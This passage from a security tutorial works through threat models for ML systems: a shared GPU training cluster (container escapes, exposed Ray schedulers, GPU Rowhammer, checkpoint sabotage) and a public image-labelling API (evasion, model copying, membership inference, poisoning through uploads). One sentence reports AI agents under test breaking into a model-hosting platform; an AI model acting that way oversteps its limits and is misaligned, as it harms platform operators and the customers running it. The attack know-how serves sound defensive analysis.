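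Sign-up checks have the most influence on the third and fourth places. If a fake account costs $1, 10,000 of them cost $10,000, which a film's promoter might well pay. If a phone number check raises the price to $10 per account, the same attack costs $100,000. Fake phones that stall rounds also enter through the sign-up page, so this one control reduces the risk in three cells.

Protecting the first cell with secure aggregation can make the third worse, because the server can no longer use the median or Krum. It could still enforce norm clipping by requiring a proof from each phone, and clipping stopped PIECK on matrix factorisation. This is a reason to prefer matrix factorisation unless the neural model is clearly better at recommending films.

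The test datasets are small, so the third cell's likelihood could be too high or too low. A real service has more users, so 0.1% of them would be hundreds or thousands of accounts instead of two or six. But it may also have a much larger catalogue, in which case fewer honest phones would train on each item. In a shop with a million users and a million products, where each phone trains on 100 fillers, only about 100 honest phones would train on an unsold product, and an attacker could match them with 100 accounts.

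The priorities also depend on what the app recommends. An unwanted film is a nuisance, but the same attack on an app that suggests medicines or news could do serious harm, and the integrity of gradients might then be the top priority.

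## Worked example: a multi-tenant training cluster

In this example, a provider rents out 600 hosts (server computers), each with eight data-centre GPUs, for $2 per GPU per hour. Customer A trains a language model on 4,096 of the 4,800 GPUs, and 20 smaller customers use the other 704. The provider also has a few dozen workstation cards that customers take turns using to try out code and test half-trained models.

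Customers submit their programs in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and gives it a private view of files and processes, but all the containers on a host share one operating system. The scheduler puts containers wherever GPUs are free, so many hosts run A's containers next to other customers'. The scheduler is built on Ray, an open-source framework for running jobs across many machines, and anyone on the cluster's internal network can send it a job without logging in. Customers also share storage and the network.

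### Four boundaries

A tenant is a customer whose work runs on the shared equipment. The control plane is the scheduler and the other services that manage the cluster.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What an attacker gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant and host | Containers, and their requests to the operating system and GPU driver | Control of the host and every container on it |
| Tenant and tenant | Network traffic, shared storage, and memory on the test cards | Access to another customer's work, or a way to disturb it |
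| Tenant and control plane | Jobs, settings and passwords | The ability to run programs on any machine |
| Customer and operator | Everything the customer stores or computes | Whatever the provider's administrators can reach |

The grid shows the risks from customer A's point of view. Likelihood uses the same bands as in the recommender example, with high above 20% a year and low below 2%. Harm is high if the attack costs A more than 1 million dollars or exposes A's data or its whole model, and low if it costs A less than 100,000 dollars. All the ratings are judgements about this imaginary cluster.

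| Cell | Boundary | Attack | Evidence | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, confidentiality | Tenant and host | Another customer breaks out of its container and reads A's data | Deployed system | Medium | High |
| Training data, integrity | Tenant and control plane | An intruder takes a storage password from a job's settings and changes labels | Real incident for the password, none found for the labels | Low | High |
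| Training data, availability | Customer and operator | A thief with an administrator's account deletes the dataset, of which A has another copy | Real incidents in other systems | Medium | Low |
| Weights, confidentiality | Tenant and control plane | Another customer, or someone who has broken into its account, sends Ray a job that copies A's checkpoints | Real incident for the access, none confirmed for the copying | High | High |
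| Weights, integrity | Tenant and host | A customer who has broken out of its container alters a checkpoint | None found | Low | High |
| Weights, availability | Tenant and control plane | An intruder with a stolen storage password deletes all the checkpoints | Real incidents in other systems | Medium | High |
| Gradients, confidentiality | Customer and operator | An administrator records A's unencrypted gradient traffic | Follows from the design | Low | Medium |
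| Gradients, integrity | Tenant and tenant | Another customer's program poses as one of A's workers | None found | Low | Medium |
| Gradients, availability | Tenant and control plane | An intruder's hidden program takes computing time from one of A's workers and slows the whole job | Real incident | High | Medium |
| Predictions, confidentiality | Tenant and control plane | Another customer reads A's test questions and answers in Ray's job logs | Real incident | High | Low |
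| Predictions, integrity | Tenant and control plane | An intruder edits test results, so A keeps a worse checkpoint | None found | Low | Medium |
| Predictions, availability | Tenant and tenant | Another customer crashes a test card while A is using it | Laboratory | Low | Low |

### A container escape through the GPU software

Containers need supporting software to use a GPU, and on NVIDIA hardware this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a container take over its host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a small set-up program that the toolkit runs on the host as root, with full administrator rights, while a container starts. This program accepted settings from the customer's container, including a standard Linux setting that tells a program to load extra code. A customer could point that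 setting at code in its own container, and the host would run the code as root.

Root access to one host exposes all four assets. The attacker can read A's training examples as they load, copy the weights from a worker's memory, and change gradients before they enter the all-reduce. Each data-parallel worker has the full set of weights, so one host is enough to steal the model. The attacker can also take the passwords that A's containers use for shared storage and use them to reach the whole dataset and every checkpoint.

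Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container Toolkit+4* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0 and rates its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. An analyst who listed the flaw only under stolen data would miss its effects on integrity and availability.

There is less evidence on likelihood. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation, but CISA made it on 18 July 2025, only a day after Wiz published the details. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. It also reports that other container escapes gave its researchers access to customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

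Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Administrators should check the toolkit version directly, because sources disagree about the GPU Operator, a larger package that installs the toolkit. Wiz lists Operator version 25.3.1 as affected, while Positive Technologies lists it as fixed. A firewall doesn't help, because the attack arrives inside a container that the customer is allowed to submit.

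Updating doesn't protect against the next flaw of this kind. Wiz recommends using at least one stronger barrier in addition to containers, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer its own operating system. An attacker who escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine.

### A scheduler that trusts its network

Ray runs whatever program its job interface receives. Security databases list this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute that, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. Many users have put it on the open internet anyway. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, attackers used the interface from September 2023 to March 2024 against targets in education, biopharma and other sectors. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* puts the number of compromised servers in the thousands.

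Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign by different attackers, which they found in November 2025 and which may have started in September 2024. The attackers mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but what they did affects several cells:

- They used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their program on every machine in a cluster.
- They took database passwords from the settings of running jobs. They could also see users' requests, source code and models.
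- One server had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's code, models and datasets.
- They stopped some legitimate jobs to free up processors. Elsewhere they took only about 60% of a machine's capacity to avoid notice.

Lumelsky and Elbaz confirm that the attackers stole passwords, but say only that the attackers could have copied the models. They also count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some of these are decoys that researchers set up, and the number of victims is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

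Keeping Ray off the internet would have stopped these campaigns, but it isn't enough here, because 20 other customers are already on the internal network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) notes that since version 2.52.0 Ray can require a secret token with each job, but the provider has to switch this on. Even then, if all the customers share one Ray cluster, a customer with a valid token can still send a job to a machine that is working for A. Each customer therefore needs its own Ray cluster on its own section of the network.

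The provider should also measure GPU use on the hosts themselves. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge, arranged in rows. Rapidly rereading one row can drain charge from its neighbours until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. They found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off.

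The attacker and the victim take turns using the same card. The attacker releases a block of memory that contains a weak bit, waits until the victim's program receives that block, and then hammers the rows next to the weak bit. If that bit holds the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, flipping it makes the weight enormous. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other classifiers did as badly.

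Those figures are the worst result from 50 attempts per model, each aimed at a different weight, although eight attempts were usually enough. Flipping a bit in the fraction part of a weight had almost no effect. Lin and colleagues attacked finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what a flip would do to a training run.

#### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory stores a short check code next to each block of data. On the A6000, a block appears to be 16 bytes, and the result depends on how many of its bits flip:

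| Flips in one block | What the card does | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs it | Nothing |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it | Every program on the card stops, and the card needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake them for a single flip and "repair" the wrong bit | The program continues with wrong data |

GPUHammer produced only single-bit flips, so error correction stopped it. In the GPUHammer tests, error correction took up about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Three later attacks used bit flips to take over the host computer, but error correction stopped them too.

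Error correction did not stop the newest attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to hammer the rows next to the target much harder while still evading the memory's built-in protection. With error correction off, an A6000 had about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, tests of four memory banks caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without detecting the mistake.

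An attacker could therefore crash the card about once an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the card is out of service for 5.5 hours a day. After nine unrepairable errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card also flags itself for replacement, which the provider or manufacturer pays for.

Lin and colleagues also gained root on the host. They took about four days to find suitable weak bits, then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. The host's IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. The errors that crash the card worked for this attack only with the IOMMU off. The unnoticed error worked even with it on, but they found only one of those.

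#### Which cards are at risk

GPUThor caused bit flips on four models of workstation card from the same generation. It caused none on the newer cards the researchers tried, or on the A30, the only card they tested with the stacked memory (HBM) that large data-centre GPUs use. GPUHammer had also failed on the A100, another data-centre card. A different hammering pattern might still work on these cards, so the results are reassuring but don't prove the cards are safe.

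In this cluster, the threat is therefore mainly to the shared test cards. It is the entry in the cell for the availability of predictions. It ranks second for the integrity of weights, because a customer with root on a host can deliberately change any weight in a checkpoint, which is easier than relying on a weak bit being in the right place.

According to OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA advises operators to turn on error correction and the IOMMU, use data-centre cards where security matters more, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone isn't enough. The simplest measure for the test cards is to let only one customer use a card at a time, although that customer could still attack the host. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack code becomes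 public on 15 November 2026, so the analyst should review these ratings after that date.

### Data left in GPU memory

When a program finishes, its data can stay in memory until something overwrites it. If the system gives that memory to another customer without clearing it, the new customer can read the data.

LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf published in 2024, exploited data left behind in the small, fast memory that GPU cores use as scratch space. A second program on the same GPU could read enough of this data to reconstruct a language model's answers. The attack worked on GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not see the leak on NVIDIA GPUs.

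An operator can test for leftover data by filling a card's memory with a known pattern as one customer, releasing the card, and searching for the pattern as another. The operator should test both scratch and main memory, and repeat the test after each driver update. The operator must also wipe any local disks before reassigning a host to another customer.

### What confidential computing protects

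Confidential computing moves the boundary between customer and operator. It uses the same kind of trusted hardware that can inspect updates for a federated server, but protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. The GPU accepts commands only from that virtual machine, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. Before A sends any data, the hardware signs a statement that identifies the machine and the software it started, a step called attestation.

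The boundary then contains the processor, the GPU and A's own software, and excludes the administrators, the host's operating system and the other customers. NVIDIA's version also gives each customer whole GPUs. Lin and colleagues note that this would prevent their attack on another customer's weights.

Several attacks in the grid would still work. The operator can still switch the machine off, so availability is no better. Files in shared storage are safe only if A encrypts them and releases the key after a successful attestation. Confidential computing does not secure an open job interface, because a job that Ray accepts runs inside the boundary with access to the unencrypted data. The protection also slows training, since workers on different machines have to encrypt and check their gradients at every step.

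#### Physical attacks

The manufacturers largely exclude from their threat models attackers who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used a device built for under 1,000 dollars that sits between a processor and its DDR5 memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted result, and the attack used these repeats to recover secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors.

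One of those keys signs attestation statements. With it, a dishonest operator can run A's program on an unprotected machine and still send A a valid proof of protection. The researchers extended this attack to NVIDIA's GPUs without reading any GPU memory, because A relies on the processor's statement to know that the GPU is connected to a protected virtual machine.

This attack requires physical access to the machine, time and tools, so the other 20 customers can't carry it out. The provider's technicians could, as could anyone who handles the servers before delivery. The risk is low in a guarded data centre and much higher if strangers contribute hardware from their homes. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from a list of machines known to be in the provider's building. Otherwise, a key stolen from any machine of the same type might be enough to forge an attestation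 the customer would accept.

### The cost of a lost checkpoint

Suppose customer A saves a checkpoint every three hours. An interruption at a random moment loses half an interval of work on average, which costs

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times \frac{3}{2} = 12{,}288$$

dollars. If the job takes ten minutes to restart, the idle GPUs add about 1,400 dollars.

Ordinary failures alone make this expensive. The Llama 3 run had one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 4,096 GPUs stops about every 12.4 hours, or about 58 times in a 30-day run. These stops waste about $710,000, or 12% of A's $5.9 million bill.

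Saving more often would help. If each save stops the job for a time $s$ and interruptions come every $M$ hours on average, John Young's 1974 rule gives a best interval between saves of about $\sqrt{2sM}$. With one-minute saves, that is 39 minutes. Lost work and pauses for saving then together waste about 5% of the run.

Sabotage differs from ordinary failure in its frequency and timing. With random interruptions, finishing one interval of length $T$ takes an average of

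$$M\left(e^{T/M}-1\right)$$

hours, because the job has to start the interval again after each interruption. The table ignores the time for saving and restarting.

| Cause | Running time for three hours of progress, saving every three hours | The same, saving every 39 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures, every 12.4 hours on average | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Random sabotage, once an hour on average | 19 hours | 4.2 hours |
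| Sabotage just before every save | Never finishes | Never finishes |

If A saves every three hours, an attacker who knows when it saves can stop all progress with eight interruptions a day. With 39-minute intervals, the attacker needs about 37, which gives the operator many more chances to find the source. The timing of the failures can also reveal the attack. If failures are random, about a sixth of them should fall in the last half hour of a three-hour interval. If ten out of 20 do, chance is a poor explanation, because random failures would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 20.

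Unlike a broken GPU, an intruder with A's storage password can delete checkpoints. Each deleted checkpoint sends the job back another three hours, which costs about $24,600. If the intruder deletes them all on the last day of the run, A loses nearly the full $5.9 million. A copy in another provider's storage, under a different password, limits this loss to the work done since the last copy. The contract normally requires A to pay for the repeated hours, even when the provider's hardware caused the failure.

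### Ranking the cells

The confidentiality of weights ranks first because any customer on the network can use the open job interface, criminals have already exploited it elsewhere, and A can't recall a stolen model. The confidentiality of training data is second. The availability of weights is third, but would rank lower if A kept a copy with another provider. The availability of gradients is fourth because interference is likely but each incident does relatively little damage. The confidentiality of predictions is fifth because the logs contain only A's own tests.

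In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into a model-hosting platform. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore a weaker reason to rate a software attack as unlikely, and a customer's own agents might now attempt one without the customer intending it. The incident is no reason to raise the likelihood of attacks that need someone in the building. Suppose the analyst had put the chance of a container escape at 0.1% a year for each of the other 20 customers, which gives about a 2% chance of at least one escape a year. Raising the figure to 1% each gives about 18%. One incident can't show how large the increase should be, so the analyst should record the whole range, from 2% to 18%.

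#### Dedicated hosts or shared ones

On a dedicated host, only one customer's containers run at a time, so an escaped attacker finds nobody else's work there. However, A's training data is also within reach of the job interface. The analyst might put the chance of theft by that route at 25% a year, or 1% once Ray requires tokens and each customer has a separate Ray cluster. If the two routes are independent, the combined chances are:

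| Arrangement | Yearly chance that someone steals A's training data |
|---|---|
| Shared hosts, open job interface | 39% |
| Dedicated hosts, open job interface | 25% |
| Shared hosts, closed job interface | 19% |
| Dedicated hosts, closed job interface | 1% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds across a wide range of values. Either measure alone leaves the other route open. The provider should close the job interface first, since that costs little and protects every customer.

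Dedicated hosts would cost A almost nothing extra, because its 4,096 GPUs fill exactly 512 hosts. A customer that needs three GPUs would have to rent eight and pay 16 dollars an hour instead of 6. Giving each small customer its own virtual machine on a shared host is a reasonable compromise. Even with dedicated hosts, A would still share storage and the network with other customers, and the hosts would not protect it against the provider's administrators.

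## Worked example: a public image API

A company labels pictures for anyone who opens an account. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back up to five labels with confidence scores, such as "dog, 93%". If a label is wrong, the customer can send a correction. The company trains its model on a GPU cluster rented from a cloud provider, which also hosts its prediction servers and storage. It retrains the model every month, partly on customers' pictures and corrections.

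Some customers use the labels to make photo libraries searchable (photo tagging), while social networks use them to block banned pictures (content moderation). The combination is realistic, since Google Cloud offers both general labels and explicit-content detection through the same API.

### Three boundaries

Anyone who can register may cross the boundary between caller and service. Pictures and corrections go in, and labels and scores come out.

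A boundary separates the service from the training pipeline. A monthly job carries strangers' pictures across it into the training set, and new weights come back to the prediction servers. An analyst could easily leave this boundary out because the company controls both sides.

The boundary between the company and its cloud provider surrounds everything else, because the provider's administrators control the machines that hold all four assets.

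| Cell | Boundary | Attacker and attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, confidentiality | Company and provider | A thief with a stolen storage password copies the training set | Real incidents in other systems |
| Training data, integrity | Caller and service, then service and pipeline | A customer uploads pictures with false corrections, and the next retraining uses them | Real incidents in other systems |
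| Training data, availability | Company and provider | A criminal encrypts the training set, of which the company has a backup | Real incidents in other systems |
| Weights, confidentiality | Caller and service | A rival trains a copy on the service's answers | Deployed system |
| Weights, integrity | Service and pipeline | An intruder swaps the model file on its way to the prediction servers | None found |
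| Weights, availability | Company and provider | An intruder deletes the checkpoints, but the prediction servers still hold the current weights | Real incidents in other systems |
| Gradients, confidentiality | Company and provider | An administrator at the provider records the traffic between workers | Follows from the design |
| Gradients, integrity | Service and pipeline | An engineer from the prediction team, who still has a login for the cluster, alters the training program | None found |
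| Gradients, availability | Company and provider | Another of the provider's customers overloads a network link that the workers share | Follows from the design |
| Predictions, confidentiality | Caller and service | A customer reads other customers' stored pictures and labels, because the storage doesn't check who is asking | Real incidents in other systems |
| Predictions, integrity | Caller and service | A customer alters a picture until the service gets it wrong | Deployed system |
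| Predictions, availability | Caller and service | Someone opens many accounts and floods the service | Real incidents in other systems |

### Gradients that callers never see

Callers never receive a training gradient, but the workers exchange gradients over the provider's network at every step, and anyone with a login for the cluster may be able to change the program that computes them. The attackers in the gradient row are therefore the company's own staff, the provider and the provider's other customers.

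A caller can send queries to estimate the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel of an image. This differs from a training gradient, which is used to update the model's weights. Estimating the pixel gradient is a step towards evasion, so it belongs under the integrity of predictions.

Callers influence the training gradients indirectly, because the cluster computes them from pictures that callers submitted. But the breach happens earlier, when a false example enters the dataset, so it belongs under the integrity of training data. The analyst should revisit the gradient cells if the company lets customers fine-tune models on the shared cluster.

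### What a query costs

In September 2025, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling, after 1,000 free images a month, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*. Above 5 million images a month, the price was $1.00 per 1,000. Amazon Rekognition charges $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million and $0.80 after that, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*.

By default, a Google customer's project can label 1,800 images a minute, or 30 a second. Google Cloud counts images and not requests, so sending 16 images in one request doesn't raise the limit. Each project has its own limit, however, so an attacker with ten projects can go ten times as fast. Ignoring the free images, $n$ queries through one project cost and take

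$$0.0015\,n\ \text{dollars}, \qquad \frac{n}{1{,}800}\ \text{minutes}$$

for up to 5 million queries a month.

#### Fooling the service

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four live labelling services using only the top label. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. Against Google's service, one version of the attack succeeded on every test picture, with an average of 19 queries. Those queries cost three cents. The rate limit would allow them in less than a second, but a few seconds is more realistic because each query depends on the previous answer. The same version succeeded on 100% of pictures at Imagga, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent.

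The attack needs few queries mainly because it has a good starting pattern of raised and lowered pixels, which it derives from the picture's textures without any queries. It then reverses the pattern one patch at a time, and keeps a reversal if a fainter version of the pattern is now enough to change the label. The strongest earlier method, which starts from a uniform pattern, succeeded on only 53% of pictures at Google under the same limit.

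In these results, any wrong label counts as a success, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a dog with a car. The pictures were also ordinary photographs, not the kind that a moderation service blocks.

Watching for suspicious queries may not help much. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a defence that looks for many similar pictures in a row. It detected about three quarters of their attacks, but none after they added random noise to each query. The noisy version still succeeded on about 40% of pictures within 100 queries. Adversarial training helped more. With up to 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded about half the time against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, compared with over 95% of the time against an ordinary model of a different design.

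#### Copying the model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, copied Clarifai's live model for recognising explicit pictures. After 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16, the copy agreed with the original 95.1% of the time. At Google's price and rate limit, the same number of queries would cost $2.70 and take one minute.

The researchers had a collection of similar, unlabelled pictures. They used it to teach their copy general visual patterns before sending any queries, then queried the service with the pictures that would teach the copy most. An attacker without such a collection has to invent pictures and may need far more queries. Zhao and colleagues cite a laboratory attack that used 20 million queries to raise a copy's accuracy on small photographs from 76.8% to 88.1%. That many queries would cost $22,500 at Google or $13,200 at AWS, and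 would take nearly eight days through one Google project.

Newer attacks of this kind assume smaller budgets. *DiMEx* (2026) assumes fewer than 100,000 queries, which would cost at most $150 and take less than an hour. However, *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective extraction is, and presents a cheaper method. The $2.70 figure is for one narrow judgement, and a service with thousands of labels should be considerably harder to copy.

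#### Testing for membership

The LiRA attack, which compares a model's confidence with that of shadow models, needs so few queries per record that prices and rate limits barely affect it. Nearly all its cost is in training the shadow models. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) puts their number at 32 to 256 and considers training that many unaffordable in most realistic scenarios. Another attack, RMIA, needs one to four shadow models but more queries than LiRA.

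### Returning only the top label

The company could stop returning confidence scores and send only the most likely label. The table shows how this would affect each attack at Google's price and rate limit.

| Attacker's aim | With confidence scores | With only the top label |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the service about one picture | Up to 400 queries, $0.60, 13 seconds | 19 queries, $0.03, under a second |
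| Copy a narrow model, using similar pictures | 1,800 queries, $2.70, one minute | Perhaps 12,000 queries, $18, seven minutes |
| Test one record for membership, not counting the attacker's own models | 2 queries, $0.003, under a second | 1 query, $0.0015, under a second |

Hiding scores never makes an attack easier, because an attacker who receives them can ignore them. Two of the attacks look easier without scores only because the figures with and without scores come from different methods.

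The evasion figure in the middle column comes from *GreedyPixel* (2025), which attacked Google's and Amazon's services by changing fewer than 50 pixels per picture and monitoring the drop in the correct label's confidence. This method needs confidence scores. If the API doesn't return them, the attacker can switch to the 19-query method.

The figure of 12,000 for copying is my rough estimate. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information, while a yes-or-no label carries at most one. If a copy needs the same total number of bits either way, 1,800 queries that return scores become about 12,000 that return only labels. Some bits are more useful for training a copy than others, so the true number could be quite different. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that hiding the scores defeats attacks that rely on their exact values, but *Stabilizing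 Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) presents an attack designed to use labels alone.

Hiding the scores stops LiRA, but not membership inference. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends one altered picture per record. The attacker trains several models on similar data, then uses them to alter the picture just enough to fool a model that has never seen the original. If the service still gives the correct label, its model was probably trained on the original. On CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the attack's "member" verdicts were correct, while earlier attacks that used only labels reached at most 71.4% and needed about 10 to 6,000 queries per record. At Google's price, 6,000 queries cost $9.

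Peng and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, so the evidence for membership inference is weaker than for evasion or copying. If half of their test records were members, then in a group with only 1% members, about 20% of the records the same attack labelled as members would be members.

An attacker can therefore still pursue all three aims, while honest customers without scores can't filter out low-confidence labels. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* advises customers who are sensitive to errors to discard labels below a confidence threshold.

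A lower rate limit hinders attacks that need many queries far more than those that need few. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), the free tier of Microsoft's face-recognition service allows 20 queries a minute. At that rate, the 20-million-query copy would take almost two years and the 1,800-query copy an hour and a half, but fooling the service about one picture would take only a minute. Paying customers usually need far higher limits. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists default limits of between 5 and 100 image operations a second, depending on the operation and region.

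### From an upload to the training data

AWS may store the pictures that customers send to Rekognition and use them to improve its models, unless the customer opts out. The company in this example does the same, so anyone who can upload a picture may be able to add to the training data.

Suppose 500 pictures with a small mark and a false label are enough to plant a backdoor, and the company trains on one submission in ten. The attacker has to submit 5,000 pictures, which costs $7.50 and takes under three minutes. The attacker may not need to send corrections. If the company uses its own model to label new pictures, any picture that fools the model enters the training set with the wrong label, so evasion can also be used to poison the data.

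A source limit caps how much one customer can contribute. If the company accepts at most 20 pictures per account in each month's training data, the attacker needs 25 accounts, or five accounts for five months. At $10 for an account with a verified phone number, 25 accounts cost $250. The limit works better if it also applies to each payment card, since one person can open many accounts. Its main drawback is that a large honest customer with unusual and useful pictures can contribute only 20 a month.

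A holding period keeps new submissions out of training for, say, 30 days. This gives fraud checks and complaints time to expose a malicious account, and the company can then delete everything that account sent. If the company has a 3% chance each day of catching a malicious account, about 40% of such accounts survive the 30 days. The attacker now needs about 62 accounts to get 500 pictures through. If the accounts share a payment card, catching one may expose the others, in which case the attacker needs even more.

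The holding period also has drawbacks. A moderation model is trained on new kinds of banned picture a month later, and the company has to store customers' pictures for longer, so a thief could steal more of them.

### An early example: Husky AI

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a similar exercise from 2020. Its subject was Husky AI, a small web service that decides whether a picture shows a husky. The author drew the system in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which suggested 96 threats, then used STRIDE to review six assets, including the training images, the stored model and the public API. The author chose nine threats to test in later posts. They fit into the grid as follows:

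| Threats chosen for testing | Cell |
|---|---|
| Three ways to find or make pictures that the model gets wrong | Predictions, integrity |
| Reading the stored model | Weights, confidentiality |
| Altering the model file, and denying it afterwards | Weights, integrity |
| Tampering with the training images on disk | Training data, integrity |
| Malicious code in an outside library or in the notebook that holds the training code | Several cells |

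None of the nine involves availability or directly targets gradients, although the full list includes an attacker who deletes the training images. The author considered that risk modest because Husky AI could download the images again from Bing.

The exercise also lists poisoning through uploads, but marks it "N/A" because Husky AI didn't learn from users' pictures. That reason was sound at the time, but it would no longer hold if someone added retraining on those pictures. Other entries also depended on the system's circumstances. For example, the author accepted the risk of model theft because only a file size limit had prevented the model's publication. The company in this example can't dismiss the risk for that reason, because the model is its product.

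Evasion was awkward to classify under STRIDE. The author called it spoofing in one place and tampering in another, and suggested rate limiting as a remedy, which Husky AI didn't yet have. Rate limiting would slow an attacker who tries thousands of pictures but would barely affect one who needs 19 queries.

### Photo tagging and content moderation

The ratings below are judgements about this imaginary company, and likelihood uses the same bands as in the other examples. Harm is high if an attack exposes many people's private pictures, lets large numbers of banned pictures reach the public, or costs over $1 million. Harm is low if the attack costs less than $100,000 and causes only inconvenience. The numbers in brackets rank the top cells for each use, and the rest are too close to rank.

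| Cell | Photo tagging: likelihood, harm | Content moderation: likelihood, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, confidentiality | Medium, high (2) | Medium, high (3) |
| Training data, integrity | Low, medium | Medium, high (2) |
| Training data, availability | Medium, low | Medium, low |
| Weights, confidentiality | High, medium (3) | High, medium (5) |
| Weights, integrity | Low, medium | Low, high |
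| Weights, availability | Medium, low | Medium, low |
| Gradients, confidentiality | Low, medium | Low, medium |
| Gradients, integrity | Low, medium | Low, high |
| Gradients, availability | Medium, low | Medium, low |
| Predictions, confidentiality | Medium, high (1) | Medium, medium |
| Predictions, integrity | Low, low | High, high (1) |
| Predictions, availability | Medium, low | Medium, high (4) |

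The integrity of predictions ranks first for moderation and has the lowest rating for tagging, although the model, the attack and the three-cent price are the same. Hardly anyone gains by making a photo library mislabel a beach, and the harm is a bad search result. People who want to post banned pictures have a reason to fool the model. They can practise on their own account with the labelling service and upload only the finished picture to the social network, so the failed attempts never reach the network.

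For tagging, the greatest risk is a leak of the stored pictures, many of which are private family photographs. The company can reduce this risk by deleting uploads sooner and asking customers to opt in to retraining. A leak of the pictures a social network checks usually does less harm, because its users meant to publish most of them. An outage is worse for the social network, because it has to hold back new pictures or publish them unchecked, while a photo library can wait a day for its labels.

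Copying the model matters for both uses. A rival could use a copy to offer cheaper tagging. Someone who wants to get 10,000 banned pictures past moderation would pay about $285 for queries, and could practise on a copy for free. However, a picture that fools the copy may not fool the service.

Human review helps with moderation. AWS lets customers send answers below a confidence threshold, or a random share of all answers, to human reviewers. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes often produces a low confidence score, so the threshold catches it. An attacker who can see the scores can keep altering the picture until the wrong label scores highly, which is the best reason to hide them. Random checks can still catch these pictures. If reviewers look at a random 1% of pictures, there is a 63% chance that they see at least one of 100 altered ones.

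If the same model serves both moderation and tagging, an attacker can open a tagging account and read the scores there, even if the company hides them from moderation customers. To protect moderation, the company would need to use a separate model for it or hide the scores from everyone.
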